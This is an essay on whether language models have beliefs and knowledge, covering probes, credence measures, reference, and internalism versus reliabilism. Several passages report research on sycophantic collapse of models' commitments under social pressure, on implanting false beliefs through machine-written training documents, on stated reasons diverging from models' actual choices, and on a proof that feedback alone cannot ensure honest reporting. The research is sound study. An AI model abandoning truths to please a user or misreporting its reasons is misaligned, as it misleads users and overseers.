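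Even a state that affects the output might not be a belief. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a probe could also succeed if a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions than for false ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to know what the state does in the model as a whole. That is difficult because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would say quite different things based on them. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model meets all four criteria.

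### Belief-plus and the platypus

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. He can say this because he expects a lot of belief. On his view a guess isn't a belief, and no belief stands in isolation from others. Fierro and colleagues turn this idea into a strict condition, which they write as "belief⁺" and which can be read as "belief-plus". A model believes a proposition in the ordinary sense if it gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. It has belief-plus in a proposition *p* exactly when

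1. it believes *p*;
2. it believes every proposition that follows from *p*;
3. it believes nothing that implies that *p* is false.

They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore failed the third condition, so by this standard it did not know that platypuses are mammals.

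This verdict is harsh, because people accept generalisations like "mammals don't lay eggs" while knowing of exceptions, just as they say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't. The answers contradict each other only if "mammals" means every mammal. Many people who know what a platypus is would have answered all four questions as Llama-3 did.

The second condition is even harder to meet. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would also have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of yet. Even a simple belief has infinitely many consequences. "Platypuses are mammals" implies "platypuses are mammals or Vienna is in Peru", and so on. A single arithmetic mistake could also leave someone with no belief-plus at all. A person who thinks 91 is prime, when it is 7 × 13, believes something impossible. In standard logic an impossible proposition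 implies everything, so if implication takes in the truths of arithmetic, this belief implies the falsehood of everything else she believes.

No human meets this demand, so if knowledge required belief-plus, people would know nothing, and a language model's failure to meet it would not set the model apart from people. Fierro and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, derived from the philosopher J. L. Austin, which requires the model to get only the relevant propositions right, with high probability. They say Llama-3 passes because most mammals don't lay eggs. This standard is closer to what people expect of each other, but someone still has to decide which propositions are relevant.

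### How firmly do models hold their beliefs?

Some beliefs are so central that people hardly ever give them up. Someone who loses an argument with a flat-earther usually still believes that the Earth is round. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models protect any of their commitments in this way.

The researchers chose five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation began with one of them, and the model rejected it. They then applied up to 20 forms of pressure, none of which included evidence about the claim itself. They appealed to friendship, argued that a system trained on text can't know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it. They counted the model as giving way if it endorsed the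 falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

All 16 models gave way on at least one path. The eight available in October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough. Some of their successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but gave way later, to sceptical arguments about their own knowledge or to a running commentary on their debating tactics.

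The result is less dramatic than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues ran each test five times and treated a single lapse as enough, and they don't report how often lapses occurred. They counted suspending judgement as a lapse, just like declaring the Earth flat, but a student who has just read Descartes may say she can't be certain of anything and still act on her ordinary beliefs. The researchers also didn't run the same conversations with people.

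Some models may also have been pretending to agree. When DeepSeek's model declared the Earth flat, the user had just asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk, so an interpretationist would hesitate to say that its belief had changed. The prompts discouraged models from accepting a claim only for the sake of argument, but Sokol and colleagues admit that this can't exclude unspoken pretence. The lapses matter more on the dispositional theory, because on that view standing by a claim under pressure is part of believing it.

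Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs and tested how deep they went. They checked whether a model used an implanted claim in tasks several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether it kept the claim when challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for facts it had already learned. Neither stating the claim in the prompt nor editing the weights directly implanted it deeply. Further training on machine-written documents that took the claim for granted often did, and the model then treated it much like genuine knowledge.

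This method worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. These implanted facts were often brittle, and probes could distinguish them from what the model had learned earlier. This is some evidence that a model's states support one another as beliefs do, even if a persistent user can change what the model says.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this support. Suppose that a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although nobody could tell from its confidence in that belief alone. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a believed statement *P* as

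γ(*P*) = (statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (all statements *x* considered)

Here *x* ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability among the statements that count as beliefs. The researchers obtained these probabilities from a probe that sorted statements into true, false and neither. They estimated Pr(*P* | *x*) by applying a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

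The study tested 12 open models on three subjects. The last column of the table shows how much each probability would typically need to change for the set to be coherent.

| Subject | Example of a true statement | Average stability | Change needed for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | Surat is in India | 0.88 | 1.5 points |
| Medical uses | Pentobarbital treats insomnia | 0.71 | 5.2 points |
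| Word definitions | A hoagy is an Italian sandwich | 0.74 | 6.2 points |

For any model and subject, no more than 0.21% of the pairs of statements were exactly coherent, but the table shows that most were fairly close. Confidence in a statement accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, so the two don't measure the same thing. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the exact stability scores depend on the choice of probe and method.

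Whether Surat is in India has nothing to do with whether Oslo is in Norway, so learning one shouldn't change a sensible believer's confidence in the other. If the probe's reading drops anyway, either the belief is fragile or the measurement is noisy, so a low score isn't a sign that the model is open to evidence.

To test whether stability affected behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar confidence and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief changed more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effects were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. This modestly supports the idea that the probe measures something the model uses.

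### When choices and stated reasons differ

If belief is a pattern of behaviour, a model's actions count as well as its words. Freedman and Toni compared the two by having models choose between options and, after each choice, name the attribute that had mattered most. In some problems the options were two drugs, each described as low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each better than the other in at least one respect. Similar problems dealt with public policy and software.

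The researchers used a model's choices in 400 problems on each theme to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. They then used these weights to predict its choices in 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, averaged over four models with and without extended reasoning. But the attribute the model named matched the one indicated by the weights in only 61.0% of cases.

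Two attributes mattered almost equally in some of these mismatches, but not in others. For 314 mismatched cases, Freedman and Toni removed each of the two attributes in turn to check which had more influence. Removing the attribute identified from the weights changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

The models' choices were therefore orderly, but their explanations were only partly right. Juliet, the professor in the candy-bar survey, also says one thing about student athletes but acts as if she believes another, and people disagreed about what she believes. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have belief-like priorities in a weak sense, limited to decisions of this kind. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the weights don't separate beliefs from preferences. A model that favours safety might believe that safe drugs give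 better results, or it might be inclined to choose whatever the prompt calls safe.

### Can a model be 75% confident?

Researchers often attribute degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences, to language models. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean these attributions literally. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring credences would work even if models had them.

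The simplest way to measure a model's credence in a claim is to ask it for a percentage. But the software picks each token partly at random, so the same model may output 75% one time and 90% the next. Researchers can instead ask the model a question many times and count the answers. If 95 of 100 answers give David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, they infer a credence of about 95%.

Keeling and Street object that the count depends on settings that the user chooses. One is the temperature, *T*, which controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. The model first gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

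*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and gives "Yes" a score of 2 and "No" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it answers "Yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it answers "Yes" 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. The model's weights haven't changed, so its credence, if it has one, shouldn't have changed either. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect how confident the model is.

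A third method uses the output probabilities directly. The difficulty, which Millière and Buckner also report, is that these are probabilities of tokens, whereas a credence is in a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way round it. They ask the model whether *p* is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "sure" and "yeah", and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing. The credence in *p* is then

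cr(*p*) = assent / (assent + dissent)

If the model gives a total probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

This formula assigns a number to any proposition one can ask about, and evasive replies don't distort that number. Hofweber and colleagues concede that it won't work for a model that lies. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in a statement and its negation add up to one, as the laws of probability require. The larger problem is that credences are supposed to explain what a thinker does, and a number that summarises how a model answers yes-or-no questions may not correspond to anything that guides the rest of its behaviour.

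### Having beliefs and understanding "believe"

Some experiments test how well models understand the word "believe", though they seem to be about what models themselves believe. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something implies that you believe it, so the second half of the sentence denies what the first half implies.

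Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models to judge sentences of this form, built from 200 propositions such as that a gate is closed. Overall, the models found them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Their judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. When a pupil was only reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without extended reasoning and 53 with it. Changing the setting had far less effect on judgments of the control sentences.

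The models may have been applying a rule from their training text, since some named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what Robin would say in various situations, and separately what situation she was likely to be in if she said the odd sentence. The two sets of answers often didn't match, and extended reasoning made this worse. None of this tests whether a model believes what it asserts, which would require looking at the model's own assertions and whatever states lie behind them.

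The same distinction applies to KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) used it to test 24 models in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*. Many had trouble when a user stated a false belief and then asked whether the user believed it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones. The models may have been correcting the user's mistake instead of answering the question. A model could do that because it had a firm belief of its own about the facts, so a poor score on KaBLE isn't evidence that a model lacks beliefs.

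## What would make a state inside a language model true or false?

Nobody can know a falsehood. It is easy to check a model's answer that Austin is the capital of Texas, but for the model to know this, some state inside it would also have to be true. The states of a language model are long lists of numbers. A number such as 0.37 isn't true or false by itself, so these states can be true or false only if they represent the world as being a certain way.

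### Predicting words and stating facts

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model, without the software that makes it a chatbot, has no notion of truth. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, whoever typed those words was really asking which words are likely to follow them in the vast body of public text. The model likewise continues "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". It has only produced likely words in all three cases, though a reader sees a fact about the Moon, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme.

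A model that has learned that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" hasn't yet learned where Burundi is. Shanahan thinks that confusing the two is a category mistake. For example, someone can know that "little" follows "twinkle twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a proposition, so nobody can know it to be true. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. But it has no standard of truth outside the text, because it can't look at the world or settle a disagreement with another speaker.

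Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not claiming that language models are nothing more than token predictors, as some readers had thought. He thinks the word originally applied to creatures that find things out and act differently as a result. If you ask someone whether a pot is full of water, she can go and look. A simple chatbot can't, so the word fits it only loosely. The word fits better once a system can take in images, retrieve web pages or control a robot.

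Shanahan is right that a correct completion doesn't prove knowledge. He also claims that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to whether a sequence of words is true, but this doesn't follow from how the model is trained. "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation largely because Armstrong did walk on the Moon and people wrote about it. The statistics of text depend partly on the facts, so a mechanism that helps with prediction might respond to the facts too, though experiments are needed to show whether any does.

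### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intent from the expression. The intent usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents.

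They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similarly worded messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

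Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models have learned from far more text than two islanders' conversations, and Millière and Buckner cite studies in which these models match people on commonsense reasoning. But good advice about bears wouldn't refute the whole argument, because Bender and Koller also hold that the octopus's successful replies meant nothing until A interpreted them. The same could be true of an octopus with better replies.

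The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a puzzle in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters and never to the things they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains how this applies to neural networks. A language model turns words into vectors, or lists of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the characters in a dictionary, but the closeness of the vectors for "coconut" and "mango" doesn't connect either one to any fruit.

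Gomes and Shyam (2024) reply in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that nobody needs direct contact with a thing to know about it. People can use what they know as evidence for further knowledge, and centuries of writers have put a great deal of knowledge into text, which is how people today know about Julius Caesar. But a reader of Roman history already understands most of the words, while the octopus understands none and can't use the knowledge in the messages until something connects their words to the world.

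### Reference without acquaintance

A speaker may need to do very little for their words to be about someone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke's sentence is false because Kurt Gödel, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, proved it. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, so it isn't false.

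Luke has never met Peano, and all he has read about him is one short article consisting of that mistaken sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, yet he has said something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a word refers because of its history. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man himself, while the ants belong to no such community. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this theory of reference, which is called externalist because it holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind.

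Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on Earth used "water" to refer to H₂O, and their twins used it to refer to XYZ. If this is right, the word "water" would refer to different liquids in the outputs of two language models with identical weights, one trained on Earth's texts and the other on identical texts from Twin Earth, and nobody could tell from a model's weights which liquid its word referred to.

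On this view, a model has more than the forms of words. It has words that people have used to refer to things, and these words might keep their reference even if the model has no access to their history. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, as Luke does. They see some reason to think it does, because chatbots use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved that the words refer.

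The main objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, raised in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), concerns intention. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains. Luke can be wrong about everything Peano did and still intend to use the name as his classmates do, so his case doesn't show that someone can borrow a name without that intention.

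Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the required intention, because it ensures that the model continues the patterns of use in its training text. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Lederman and Mahowald think that a model's output inherits its meaning from the human text it derives from. But models also seem able to invent names, for example for part of a picture they have just made out of typed characters, and an invented name has no earlier use to inherit its meaning from. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have the required intentions after all, if attributing intentions to them is the best way to explain what they do.

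Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoid the dispute by arguing that meaning needn't come from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there are no such machines. It gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, and text contains many such connections. They might be enough for understanding, but as Millière and Buckner point out, it is hard to get from the connections between words to the conditions under which a sentence is true.

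### What a state was selected to do

Knowledge would require true states inside the model as well as true sentences in its output. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words refer, but they set aside whether the model itself refers. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the model has beliefs that could be true, because the words in a printed encyclopedia also refer and the book has no beliefs.

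A state can be about something only if it can be wrong. Millière and Buckner use a frog to illustrate why this is difficult to explain. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's nervous system, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog would never make a mistake. Many philosophers therefore argue that what a state is about depends on its function. On this view, if natural selection preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state is about flies, and a frog that responds to a bee has made an error.

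In a language model, training takes the place of natural selection. Pretraining favours states that help predict text. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a state that registers the plural "keys" helps the model choose "are" over "is". Such a state can be wrong only about grammar. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training also selects states for being about the world, because it favours factually accurate answers. A state that leads to the answer "Austin" would then have survived partly because Austin is the capital of Texas, and a similar state could be wrong about another capital.

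Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to be about the world, and that having one wouldn't be enough to make them so. In an example from Shanahan that supports the second point, a model trained on captioned pictures may produce the word "dog" because it has detected a kennel, which often appears in pictures of dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think having states about the world may be a crucial step towards knowledge but is probably not enough for it, and they don't claim that any model knows or understands anything.

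This argument is weak because human raters reward the answers they approve of. In Shanahan's view, post-training only slightly changes the question put to a model: of the words that raters would most approve of, which are likely to come next? A state selected in this way might have the function of tracking approval rather than truth.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about weather reports. The reports give measurements such as temperature and rainfall, but not whether the sun was shining, which the developers can't observe either. Asked about the sun, the system could give its own best guess or the answer that its evaluators would judge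 to be true. If both approaches give the same answers throughout training, feedback rewards them equally.

The theorem is about what a system reports and assumes that the system has beliefs about the weather, so it can't show that a model's states aren't about the world. It does suggest that accurate ratings alone won't settle whether training has selected for truth or for approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that raters approve of "Austin" because Austin is the capital, so that fact helps explain why the model's state survived. This answer works when the raters have checked the fact, but not when they share the model's mistake.

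### Does a model represent the world or only text?

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models don't represent the world directly. He treats a model as something people use, like a map, and asks what it represents. Suppose the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet". The output could represent a kind of astronomical object or an English word. Ruyant thinks it represents the word.

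Ruyant gives three reasons. First, some tokens are fragments, as when a model divides "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which don't stand for parts of anything in the world. Second, developers who wanted a model of the world would have trained it on data about the world rather than on text. Third, the developers call it a language model. Ruyant admits that these reasons are debatable. The first is especially weak, because the printed word "Venus" refers to the planet even though its letters don't stand for parts of the planet.

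On his view, a model represents a class of appropriate text, and its makers decide what is appropriate when they select the training data and tune the model. Someone who gets lost in Brussels with a map of Lisbon can't complain that the map is inaccurate, because it isn't a map of Brussels. Someone who relies on a model for facts about the world is also misusing it. He doesn't count hallucinations as defects, because tracking the truth isn't one of the model's functions. He treats a conversation with a chatbot as a kind of fiction in which the user imagines how an exchange with a helpful assistant would go.

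Ruyant's own criterion may count against this conclusion. He holds that what a model represents depends on norms of use, which can come from its makers or from settled practice. He also includes factual constraints among the standards of appropriate text. If developers train an assistant to be accurate and people routinely ask it for facts, it is less clear that asking it for facts is misuse. He would say that companies encourage misuse by presenting their products as agents. The disagreement is then about which norms count, and examining the model could not settle it.

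Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what a state inside the model is about, while Ruyant asks what the whole model represents for the people who use it. A barometer represents air pressure for its owner even though no part of it believes anything, and an animal can have beliefs without anyone using it as a model. Ruyant could therefore be right about how chatbots should be used without having shown that their internal states are only about text.

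### Truth and popularity

Even if a model has states about the world, the state that seems to mark a statement as true might only mark it as something people commonly say. Testing the model on popular misconceptions or rarely stated truths can distinguish these possibilities, but most test questions can't.

| Statement | True? | Commonly said? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Peru | No | No |
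| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is longer than the Thames | Yes | No |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. If researchers train one on statements like the first two, it can classify them all correctly by tracking either property. Testing it on the other two would show which property it had learned.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements differ in a simple, linear way in a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* of its own and adds up the results:

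score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

A linear probe computes a score from a model's activations and classifies a statement as true if the score is above zero. Herrmann and Levinstein picture this with only two activations, so that each statement is a dot on a page. The true statements lie towards one end of an arrow and the false ones towards the other, but the arrow's direction may correspond to how familiar the statements are rather than whether they are true.

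Negation makes it easier to check whether a probe tracks truth, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves most of its words unchanged. The probe that Herrmann and Levinstein tested on negated sentences failed this check, and Millière and Buckner report that such probes do worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. A probe that had learned nothing useful would be right about half the time, so a lower score suggests that the probe is tracking something that correlates with truth in the original statements but with falsehood in their negations.

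As a simplified example, suppose a model's activations contain two numbers. The first is 1 if the places named in a sentence usually go together and 0 if they don't. The second is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't.

- "Paris is in France" is (1, 0) and true.
- "Paris is in Peru" is (0, 0) and false.
- "Paris is not in France" is (1, 1) and false.
- "Paris is not in Peru" is (0, 1) and true.

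A probe trained on the first two sentences will learn to read the first number and get the other two sentences wrong. Training a linear probe on all four wouldn't help, because the true sentences are at opposite corners of a square and no straight line can separate them from the false ones. A linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the two numbers into a third. Success on negated sentences would therefore be evidence that the model computes more than which words go together. But the probe might still be tracking common opinion, since nearly everyone would agree that Paris is not in Peru, even though hardly anyone says so.

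More recent experiments are also open to both interpretations. The 2025 finding that correct answers and some hallucinations depend on the same components would be expected if those components respond to strong associations, whether true or false. In 2026, Dies and colleagues found that their probes' readings for city locations were nearly coherent, but common opinion about where cities are is also nearly coherent, because it is mostly correct.

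The experiments in which Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs are more informative, because they changed what the training text asserted while the facts stayed the same. Probes could not distinguish many of the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, so the state they measured had followed the text. That state may still represent more than what the text asserts, since a person who read the same documents might also be misled. When an implanted claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the probes could often still distinguish it, even though the new documents presented it as true. A count of assertions in those documents can't explain this, but a count over all the model's training text might, because the earlier text had probably contradicted the claim many times.

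The Great Wall example raises the same difficulty as the frog example. Suppose a model answers that the Wall is visible from the Moon, and a probe finds the state that usually goes with true statements. This state might wrongly represent the claim as true, or correctly represent it as commonly said.

Millière and Buckner describe a test for grammatical errors that researchers could adapt. If a model wrongly produces a plural verb, researchers can check whether its internal state marks the subject as plural, change that state to singular, and see whether the verb changes too. For the Great Wall, they would change the state from true to false and ask the model several questions. If the model then answered that the Wall is not visible and left it off a list of things to photograph from the Moon, but still answered that many people believe the myth, the state would be working as a mark of truth.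 If the change mainly affected the answer about what people believe, the state would look more like a record of popular opinion. As with the frog, researchers would still need a theory of content to say what the state is supposed to track.

A model that answers correctly about the Great Wall hasn't passed the test either. The myth is so well known that corrections are also common, and the model could be repeating those.

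## Must a knower be aware of its justification?

Suppose a language model has a state that works as a true belief that Austin is the capital of Texas. On the traditional analysis, the model knows this only if the belief is justified. A few philosophers reject that requirement. Most accept it but disagree about whether a believer has to be aware of what justifies the belief. It is far from clear that a language model is aware of anything, so whether it can have knowledge may depend on who is right.

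### Is true belief enough?

Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. *‘Knowledge is true belief’ rebutted* finds both of his arguments inconclusive. The first offers counterexamples to the further conditions that other philosophers have proposed. The second is a dilemma about why justification matters. If it matters only because it helps people reach true beliefs, Sartwell argues, it is a means to knowledge or a test for it, not a part of it. If it matters for its own sake, people who want knowledge have two goals, which can conflict because a well-justified belief may be false.

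The dilemma conflates whether justification is only a means with whether knowledge includes anything besides true belief. Hofmann (2005) describes these questions as largely independent. Someone could think justification is only a means and still insist that knowing involves using it. Similarly, navigation is only a means of reaching an island, but a sailor washed ashore by a storm has reached it without navigating.

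Most philosophers reject Sartwell's view that knowledge is true belief because of cases like William's, who felt sure for no reason that his coin would land tails. Sartwell says that a guess isn't a belief, but William felt sure, so he wasn't guessing in that sense. The philosopher W. G. Lycan adds that the view leaves no room for modesty. Someone who believes that a meeting is on Tuesday takes that to be true. If knowledge were true belief, she would have to conclude that she knew it, and could never sensibly say "I believe it's on Tuesday, but I don't know".

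Computer scientists seem to like Sartwell's definition of knowledge as true belief more than philosophers do. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. They found that 52% of the computer scientists agreed with the definition, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed with it.

### Internalism, externalism and reliabilism

Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* states this as the claim that if two thinkers are exactly alike internally, whatever one is justified in believing, the other is too. Some internalists count a thinker's mental life as internal, while others, called accessibilists, count only what the thinker could discover by reflection. Externalists hold that two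 people could have the same experiences and apparent memories, and one could be justified where the other isn't, because her eyesight is reliable or her original source was a good one.

Something is "external" in this sense if the knower can't discover it by reflecting. The acidity of a person's blood is external, even though it is inside her body. A model's weights are inside the computer, but they would be external too if the model couldn't discover them by reflecting. The externalism of Kripke and Putnam is a different view, about what words refer to.

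The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It says that a belief is justified when the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains why Goldman focused on what causes a belief. Suppose that Arthur has excellent evidence that his team will win, but believes it will win only because he wants it to. His belief isn't justified, even though his evidence would be enough to justify it. Wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation tend to produce false beliefs, while seeing, remembering and good reasoning tend to produce true ones.

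Goldman's theory has two main principles:

1. If a reliable process produces a belief without relying on other beliefs, as eyesight does, the belief is justified.
2. If a belief results from inference, it is justified when the beliefs it started from are justified and inferences of that kind mostly lead from truths to truths.

The share of true beliefs has to be well above half but needn't be 100%. Neither principle requires awareness, so neither excludes a language model that has beliefs. To apply them, someone would still have to choose which of the model's processes to measure, which is notoriously difficult.

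### Two reliable believers who seem not to know

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. He has no evidence about where the President is, but the belief is true and his clairvoyance produced it. According to simple reliabilism, the belief is justified. BonJour thinks it isn't, because Norman himself has no reason to think it is true.

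In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from, and has never checked them against a thermometer. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denies that he knows it, because Truetemp has no idea that his information is correct.

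Externalists sometimes answer with examples that support their view. In one, by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, a young British woman of Arab descent called Nour leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she can't identify anything he did to suggest it. He is racist, and she unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks Nour knows that he is racist even though, like Norman, she can't say why she believes it.

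Other externalists accept BonJour's verdict and add a condition to reliability. Jack Lyons requires non-inferential beliefs to come from what he calls a primal system. Such a system doesn't work through a train of reasoning that the believer could introspect, and it develops through both learning and innate constraints. Eyesight qualifies, but Truetemp's device doesn't, and Norman's power probably doesn't either, since readers tend to imagine that he acquired it in some accident. A language model's recall of a capital city might qualify, because it develops through training within limits set by the network's design. It is disputable whether those limits count as innate constraints, but Lyons's condition doesn't clearly exclude models as it does Truetemp.

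### The demon's victims

The new evil demon problem instead tests whether justification requires reliability. In the thought experiment, a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but nothing they seem to see is there. Their perception is almost always wrong, so simple reliabilism implies that their beliefs about their surroundings are unjustified. Yet they respond to their experiences just as sensibly as we do. Internalists conclude that they are just as justified as we are, and that justification therefore doesn't require reliability.

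Goldman later suggested judging a process by how reliable it would be in normal surroundings, meaning those that fit our general beliefs about the world. The victims' perception would pass that test. Other externalists say the victims are reasonable or blameless but not justified. Internalists such as Stewart Cohen reply that "reasonable" and "justified" mean virtually the same thing.

### Smithies on consciousness

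Declan Smithies goes further than most internalists in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), arguing that all justification depends on phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. He summarises part of the case in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* on The Brains Blog.

People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in a large area of their visual field. When they are shown an X or an O in that area and made to guess which it is, many are right much of the time. They usually don't form a belief about the shape until they have learned how good their guesses are. Smithies thinks this caution is entirely rational. He concludes that the unconscious information did not justify a belief, because if it had, their caution would have been a failure to respond to evidence.

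Smithies then imagines a patient with super-blindsight, who spontaneously believes that there is an X without having to guess. He thinks this belief is unjustified as well, since being disposed to believe something doesn't make it rational to believe it. The patient still lacks the conscious experience of seeing an X.

Smithies argues in The Brains Blog's *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification* that a state can justify a belief only if the believer is always in a position to know whether she is in that state. He thinks only beliefs and conscious states meet this condition, and he defines beliefs partly by their tendency to cause conscious judgements. If unconscious information could justify a belief, someone might be justified in thinking "There's an X there, and I have no justification for believing so", which he finds absurd. He also holds that philosophical zombies know nothing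 about the world. These are imaginary creatures that behave and process information as people do but have no consciousness. If he is right, a language model without consciousness knows nothing either, however accurate it is.

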